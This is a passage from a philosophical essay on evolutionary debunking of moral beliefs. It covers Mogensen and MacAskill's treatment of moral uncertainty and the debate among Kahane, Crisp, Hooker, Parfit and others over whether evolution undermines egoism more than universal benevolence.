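Electrocuting scores 16.2 and refusing 13.8. If you had been 70% confident in deontology and certain that pain is bad, refusing would have won by 19 to 11, so debunking deontology changes what you should do. Debunking the badness of pain doesn't change it, because if pain is indifferent, the options are equal under both theories and those columns add the same amount to each total. With confidence *p* that pain is bad, electrocuting leads by 8*p*, which is positive unless *p* is zero.

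The result holds without such precise scores, but it depends on using a rule that combines theories. When theories only rank the options, Mogensen and MacAskill use the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many alternatives rank below it minus how many rank above it, weighted by confidence in each theory. Electrocuting gets 0.12 and refusing gets −0.12. If you instead followed only the theory you thought most likely, and counted each column as a separate theory, you would follow the version of utilitarianism on which pain is indifferent, at 49%, and it would not matter what you did. You would get different advice if you counted utilitarianism as one theory. Mogensen and MacAskill reject following the most likely theory because the advice depends on such arbitrary choices.

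Rights create more difficulty because electrocuting people without their consent might violate their rights even if it does them no harm. To represent this, Mogensen and MacAskill change the scores that deontology assigns if pain is indifferent, giving electrocuting 10 and refusing 20. At 30% confidence that pain is bad, electrocuting still scores higher, but only by 15.15 to 14.85. At 10%, refusing scores higher, by 15.95 to 14.05. If *p* is the confidence that pain is bad, electrocuting now leads by 11*p* − 3, so the two options tie when *p* is 3/11, or about 27%.

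They accept that debunking the badness of pain will therefore change what we should do in some cases. They expect it to make no difference where theories disagree only about how to weigh harms and benefits, for example over whether people may give extra weight to their own well-being. This covers much, but not all, of the dispute about partiality. Someone might think he owed his brother loyalty even if nothing were good or bad for either of them, and this duty would affect the totals in the same way as the right.

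Combining utilitarianism with the view that pain is good reverses its usual recommendations, so any confidence in this combination cancels an equal amount of confidence in ordinary utilitarianism. Someone with 38% confidence in the ordinary theory and 2% in the reversed one should act as if they had 36% in the ordinary theory, none in the reversed one, and the other 4% in a theory that ranks all options equally. In the version with rights and 30% confidence that pain is bad, electrocuting loses its entire lead if just 1.5 percentage points move from utilitarianism on which pain is neither good nor bad to utilitarianism on which pain is good.

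Mogensen and MacAskill think our confidence that pain is good should stay far too low to matter much. They compare this view to the idea that it is good to have an odd number of hairs on one's left shin. We reject that idea because nothing supports it, not because natural selection gave us a special intuition against it. If we become less sure that pain is bad, the simplest alternative is that it is neither good nor bad. This seems right but incomplete. If debunking removed all the evidence that pain is bad, we would have no more support for thinking it bad than for thinking it good. As they explain, the view that pain is bad remains more credible largely because debunking arguments might be unsound.

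That chance creates a problem for the table, which assumes that whether pain is bad is independent of which moral theory is true. Mogensen and MacAskill say debunking arguments can fail because of faulty principles about knowledge or mistakes about evolutionary explanation, among other reasons. Many such errors would undermine the case against deontology as well as the case against the badness of pain. Suppose you are 70% confident that debunking works, and that if it does, utilitarianism is true and pain is indifferent. If it fails, pain is bad and you return to 70% confidence in deontology. You are now 79% confident in utilitarianism overall and, as before, 30% confident that pain is bad. Yet with the table's scores, refusing scores higher, 16.2 to 13.8, because pain matters only if debunking fails, and in that case deontology is more likely than utilitarianism.

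This is Kahane's dilemma stated in terms of probability. It can be avoided, because an argument might fail against one belief and succeed against the other, and you might think pain could be bad even if debunking works. In this example, electrocuting is again the better option if, supposing debunking works, you would still be more than about 17% confident that pain is bad. But Mogensen and MacAskill cannot say that the size of your remaining confidence never matters in cases like the original one, and the reason you still have it matters too.

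Mogensen and MacAskill ask what follows if Kahane was right to warn that evolution may debunk utilitarianism too, because impartial concern extends the limited altruism that selection favoured. They reply that rival theories stay closer to our evolved judgements and should therefore lose more credibility. If the lost confidence goes to the view that nothing matters, which favours no option, utilitarianism gains relative to its rivals even while we become less confident in it. However, distance from a discredited source is not evidence of truth. Someone who draws a bold conclusion from a liar's testimony is no better justified than someone who repeats it. Utilitarianism gains on its rivals only if it has some support that they lack, such as the rational insight that de Lazari-Radek and Singer claim for universal benevolence.

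## Whether evolution explains self-interest but not impartiality

Kahane grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer's factual claims that evolution explains belief in self-interest and that it doesn't explain belief in universal benevolence, but he has serious reservations about how they defend both claims. If those reservations are sound, the 2012 argument doesn't resolve Sidgwick's dualism, even for someone who has a good answer about pain.

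### What evolution would have to explain

Kahane thinks the evolutionary argument against egoism targets the wrong belief. Evolution plausibly explains why people believe they have reason to promote their own good. But universal benevolence also implies this, since each person's good is part of everyone's, so utilitarians cannot discredit that belief without undermining their own view. Evolution also plausibly explains the common belief that we have reason to give priority to ourselves and our kin, which does conflict with impartiality. Rational egoism goes much further, implying that a man has no reason to rescue his drowning daughter unless her death would make his own life worse. Few people believe this, and it is not obvious why selection would have led anyone to believe it.

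Kahane cites the economist Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988) for the view that egoists would have reproduced poorly in the small, close-knit communities of our distant ancestors, even if they tried to hide their egoism. Presumably their neighbours would have found them out and stopped cooperating with them. If Frank is right, evolution is more likely to explain why most people reject rational egoism than why Sidgwick found it self-evident.

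Kahane is also wary of the claim that evolution cannot explain belief in universal benevolence. People often dismiss speculative accounts of how a trait must have been useful as "just so stories", and he thinks we should be equally suspicious of "just not so stories", which confidently assert that evolution cannot explain something. He notices that authors' opinions about what evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already hold, and he allows that further inquiry may trace this belief to evolution too.

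### How far egoism is from what selection favours

Crisp had already questioned the claim about egoism when he introduced an online discussion of the 2012 paper, and Kahane credits him with a similar criticism. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, Crisp (2016) agrees that evolutionary arguments don't undermine universal benevolence, but he thinks they don't undermine egoism either. We would expect evolution to produce something like kin altruism, a concern for one's relatives as well as oneself that is neither egoistic nor impartial.

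When asked whether he would lay down his life for his brother, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not, but that he would for two brothers or eight cousins. On average we share half our genes with a full brother and one-eighth with a first cousin, so either sacrifice would leave his genes as likely to survive as before (2 × 1/2 = 8 × 1/8 = 1). Singer and de Lazari-Radek point out that the rule "propagate your genes" would therefore allow Haldane to die for two brothers or eight cousins, but would not require it unless he could save three brothers or nine cousins.

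They prefer these examples to ones about children because parents' well-being is usually so closely tied to their children's that dying for a child may not sacrifice their self-interest, whereas many people hardly know their cousins. The table below shows what each principle implies for someone who cares little about his relatives, assuming every life at stake would be equally long and good.

| Lives saved by giving up one's own | Genes saved (own life = 1) | Propagate your genes | Egoism | Universal benevolence |
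|---|---:|---|---|---|
| One brother | 1/2 | Refuse | Refuse | Either |
| Two brothers | 1 | Either | Refuse | Sacrifice |
| Three brothers | 3/2 | Sacrifice | Refuse | Sacrifice |
| Two cousins | 1/4 | Refuse | Refuse | Sacrifice |
| Nine cousins | 9/8 | Sacrifice | Refuse | Sacrifice |
| Two strangers | About 0 | Refuse | Refuse | Sacrifice |

Following egoism would hinder the spread of one's genes when many relatives are in danger, as would following benevolence when the people in danger are strangers or a few distant relatives. Which principle is further from what selection favours therefore depends on how often our ancestors faced each kind of choice, which cannot be determined from the arithmetic.

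Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that egoism is not the principle evolution would select, but they argue that it is closer to that principle than benevolence is. Someone who saves his own life can have more children or help his siblings, so looking after himself normally increases his reproductive success. Even when his interests conflict with those of his kin, the selfish choice may spread more of his genes, though the probabilities are hard to estimate. Sacrificing some of his own interests to help strangers will seldom spread more of them.

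Crisp had answered an earlier version of this reply. Our interests overlap with those of our children largely because evolution has made us love them, so he asks what our ancestors would have done if they had cared only about themselves. He doubts that they would have put up with childbirth and child-rearing, and he thinks a population of egoists would have destroyed itself in a war of all against all. Impartially benevolent ancestors would have done better, since the people they were most able to help were usually their own children.

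Singer and de Lazari-Radek respond that their own children have greatly enriched their lives, and that any normal parent would make sacrifices to save a child from great suffering. But Crisp was asking about people who don't already love their children. Singer and de Lazari-Radek add that research on whether parents are happier than other people is inconclusive, which would hardly persuade a pure egoist to have children.

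Crisp's thought experiment has a weakness too, because it compares whole populations, whereas selection works largely through differences between individuals in the same population. A selfish minority could exploit a community of perfectly benevolent people and leave more descendants. So Crisp gives good reason to doubt that selection favoured pure egoism, but no good reason to think that benevolence would have done better.

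This leaves a difference of degree. Singer and de Lazari-Radek conclude in 2016 that universal benevolence is "less likely" than egoism to have an off-track explanation, which fits their description of the argument as persuasive but not decisive. Under the stricter 2012 test of origin, a belief either had a plausible off-track explanation or did not. The weaker 2016 claim might justify trusting egoism somewhat less than benevolence, but it doesn't seem enough to dismiss a principle that Sidgwick found just as evident.

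Evolution might still explain egoism indirectly. If selection made us biased towards ourselves, that bias may be what makes egoism and similar principles attractive. The philosopher Folke Tersman argued along these lines against Crisp's weaker principle that each person has some reason, not necessarily an overriding one, to advance her own good. Crisp replies that one could debunk the impartial principle in the same way. Selection presumably made people care somewhat about others too, and benevolence widens that care until it covers everyone equally, much as egoism takes their care for themselves to an extreme.

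Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that evolution would have produced no concern for people outside one's group who could offer nothing in return. But Crisp says only that benevolence extends a concern that evolved, not that the extended concern itself evolved. Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that selection would not favour egoism itself, so they have to treat egoism, too, as an extension of something selection did favour. They would need to show that people are more likely to go wrong when they exaggerate their concern for themselves than when they widen their concern for others, and comparing the reproductive effects of egoism and benevolence does not show this.

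### Hooker's mother and daughter

Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, argues that evolutionary explanations have to be comparative, because a trait spreads by doing better than some alternative. Selection would favour egoistic over utilitarian behaviour. But suppose some people had the intuition that they should always put themselves first, and others that they should sacrifice their own good only to help their descendants survive and multiply. Hooker sees no compelling reason why the egoistic intuition would have spread instead of the other. He does not defend egoism or find it intuitively plausible.

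Hooker makes a similar point about ordinary family morality. Jack, who is too old to father more children, can help his very elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. If his mother would benefit significantly more than either of the others, and he has made no relevant promises, most people think he should help her. An egoist would tell him to help himself. Selection would presumably favour helping his daughter, because although Jack shares half his genes with each woman, only his daughter is likely to pass them on. Hooker generalises from the case that, other things being roughly equal, one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one. He thinks evolution cannot readily explain this intuition.

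Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree, and say that the example supports them. Universal benevolence already implies that we should prefer a large benefit for one person to a small benefit for another, so Hooker's principle follows from theirs. To defend partiality, he would need a principle that depends on the people being relatives. They suggest a version on which we should help the infertile relative even when a stranger would benefit more. They argue that this version has another off-track explanation, because we learn our morality from parents and other elders, who gain if we believe it.

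This is a good reply to the principle as Hooker states it. The version about the stranger may not even need a special explanation. Children become attached to their mothers when the attachment helps them survive, and that attachment need not disappear once the mother can have no more children. Hooker is confident that evolution cannot explain such loyalties, but this looks like what Kahane calls a "just not so story".

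However, the explanation from parental teaching creates a difficulty for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Hooker remarks that utilitarian intuitions might have spread through their connection with the idea of a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. If parents' interests are enough to cast doubt on loyalty to parents, this kind of religious origin should cast doubt on benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite religious traditions in support of benevolence, but those traditions are also an obvious place to look for an off-track explanation of it.

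### Parfit's shipwreck

Parfit gives the evolutionary argument more credit than Crisp or Hooker does. Singer and de Lazari-Radek report that he thinks it has some force but is not decisive, and that he now says the same about an argument of his own. In that argument, egoists criticise people who care less about a pain because it is far in the future, since its timing does not affect how bad it is. An impartialist can reply that who feels the pain does not affect how bad it is either.

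Even so, Parfit (*Conflicting Reasons*, 2016) holds that self-interest often gives us enough reason to bring about an outcome that is worse overall. In one of his cases, you have been shipwrecked and can save either yourself or a stranger with a longer life expectancy. Saving yourself would probably make the outcome only slightly worse, so Parfit thinks the moral reason against it is weak, and no stronger than your reason to give yourself many more years of happy life.

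Singer and de Lazari-Radek object that the stranger's claim looks weak only from your own standpoint. From an impartial standpoint, she has more to lose than you do. Parfit pointed out to them that your partial standpoint is also your actual one, which makes it harder to set aside. They reply that the question is which standpoint is more likely to be rational. They say that two arguments support the impartial one and only an intuition counts against it, and they think the evolutionary explanation of that intuition discredits it. They also suspect that readers who agree with Parfit are thinking about what would motivate them rather than what they have reason to do.

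The evolutionary argument works better against Parfit's view than against Sidgwick's egoist, because Parfit thinks that our own good may have extra weight, not that it is all that matters. Kahane had said that a belief of this kind would be a more appropriate target, and it is easy to see why selection would favour it. But an argument with only some force may weaken the intuition without defeating it, and a weakened intuition may be enough for Parfit, who accepts that impartial reasons often outweigh self-interest.

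### Whether evolution could also explain benevolence

Davies thinks the main strength of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's case is that benevolence seems to lack an evolutionary explanation. He finds their appeal to reason vague, because we are supposed simply to see that Sidgwick's basic principles are true, without inferring them from anything else, and it is unclear how we do this. If Davies is right, even a moderately plausible evolutionary explanation of benevolence would seriously weaken their case.

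Andes argues that there is an evolutionary explanation of impartiality. He draws on Haidt's theory that moral judgements begin as emotional responses, which people then justify with reasons. Haidt traces care to the need to protect vulnerable children, and fairness to the benefits of cooperation. Both responses can extend beyond their original objects, as when people pity a stranger's child or resent the unfair treatment of someone they will never meet. Someone with both responses may come to find it self-evident that everyone's good matters equally. Andes notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer do not discuss what Haidt's general theory implies for benevolence.

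Care and fairness explain some concern for strangers more easily than they explain complete impartiality. People usually feel both more strongly towards those close to them, so they must come to believe in some other way that distance makes no difference. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can say that people reach this belief by reasoning. But people would then be using reason to correct and extend feelings that evolution supplied, and an egoist could say that he does the same with his concern for himself.

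Andes puts more weight on the argument that, on the view of reason de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept, debunking arguments are irrelevant to Sidgwick's dualism. If careful reflection can reveal that a principle is self-evident whatever feelings first drew us to it, our evolved self-concern is no objection to egoism. If such feelings make reflection unreliable, we have reason to doubt benevolence as well. Andes concludes that evolution debunks either both principles or neither, so the dualism remains. This is a little too simple, because evolved feelings might distort our thinking about ourselves more than our thinking about strangers. It would then be reasonable to trust our thinking about strangers more, though this again supports only a difference of degree.

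Hauskeller denies that the belief in benevolence would be more reliable if evolution could not explain it. He finds it paradoxical that a belief should become more credible because it does nothing to help us survive. The inference would be reasonable if insight were the only other explanation, but many false beliefs, such as the belief that thirteen is unlucky, have no obvious reproductive advantage. Hooker gives examples of other causes of belief that do not track the truth: an emperor may impose a religion, a charismatic person may make an idea popular, or people may confuse one idea with another.

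According to Hooker, de Lazari-Radek and Singer recognise in their book that lacking an evolutionary explanation does not show an intuition to be true. He takes them to propose that when two widely shared intuitions conflict and only one has an off-track explanation, we have good reason to prefer the other. The rule is sensible, but its result depends on how hard anyone has looked for explanations. Biologists have obvious reasons to study selfishness and care for relatives, but much less reason to study how a few philosophers came to accept an abstract principle of impartiality.

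### Crisp's later doubts about self-interest

In his 2025 paper, Crisp still thinks egoism can resist debunking at least as well as benevolence. But he has come to doubt that self-interest is rational, and his main reasons have little to do with evolution.

Since evolution has given us some benevolence as well as some self-interest, he looks for another difference between them. He says the utilitarian principle rests on value, while self-interest rests on identity, that is, on the fact that a benefit goes to me rather than to someone else. He imagines visiting one planet where rational beings sacrifice value for no reason, and another where such beings are entirely unselfish and give no weight to identity. The beings on the first planet seem to him more open to the charge of irrationality.

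This comparison supports a weaker claim than universal benevolence. Crisp defends only a reason to maximise happiness when all else is equal, and he says that partiality to friends and relatives might sometimes outweigh it. A mother who puts her own child first can accept this claim. If the people on the second planet are not irrational, then reason does not require selfishness, but it may still permit giving one's own good some extra weight.

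Crisp also thinks egoism depends more heavily than impartiality on the ordinary idea of a self that lasts through time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a person's continued existence consists in connections between experiences, not in a soul or any other further fact, and he came to feel less separate from other people. Crisp sees no obvious reason for this to move an egoist, who can still try to make his own series of experiences go as well as possible. A greater threat to egoism is the Buddhist view that no self persists at all, which Crisp now finds more plausible than he used to. If there are only moments of consciousness, a world with more well-being can still be better, but it is hard to make sense of what is good for a particular person, unless selves exist for just a moment.

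Utilitarians would also have to replace their principle about the equal importance of individuals with one about experiences. Crisp also suggests that in a world without selves, talk of actions and reasons is liable to give way to talk of better and worse events. This suits him, since he now regards free will as incoherent too, but Sidgwick was asking what a person ought to do. Still, doubts about the self have an advantage over the evolutionary argument, because they count against egoism without giving any reason to doubt that pain is bad.

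Crisp does not conclude that utilitarianism is correct, because philosophers who are roughly equal in knowledge and ability disagree about all these principles. He thinks that anyone without good reason to consider herself superior to the others should suspend judgement. Her view will still seem true to her, but she should stop believing it over her colleagues' views. Sidgwick's condition about disagreement supports the same conclusion, and universal benevolence fails it as clearly as egoism does. Crisp suggests that philosophers stop debating for now which moral theory is correct and concentrate on how morality evolved, how anyone could know moral truths and why people disagree about them.
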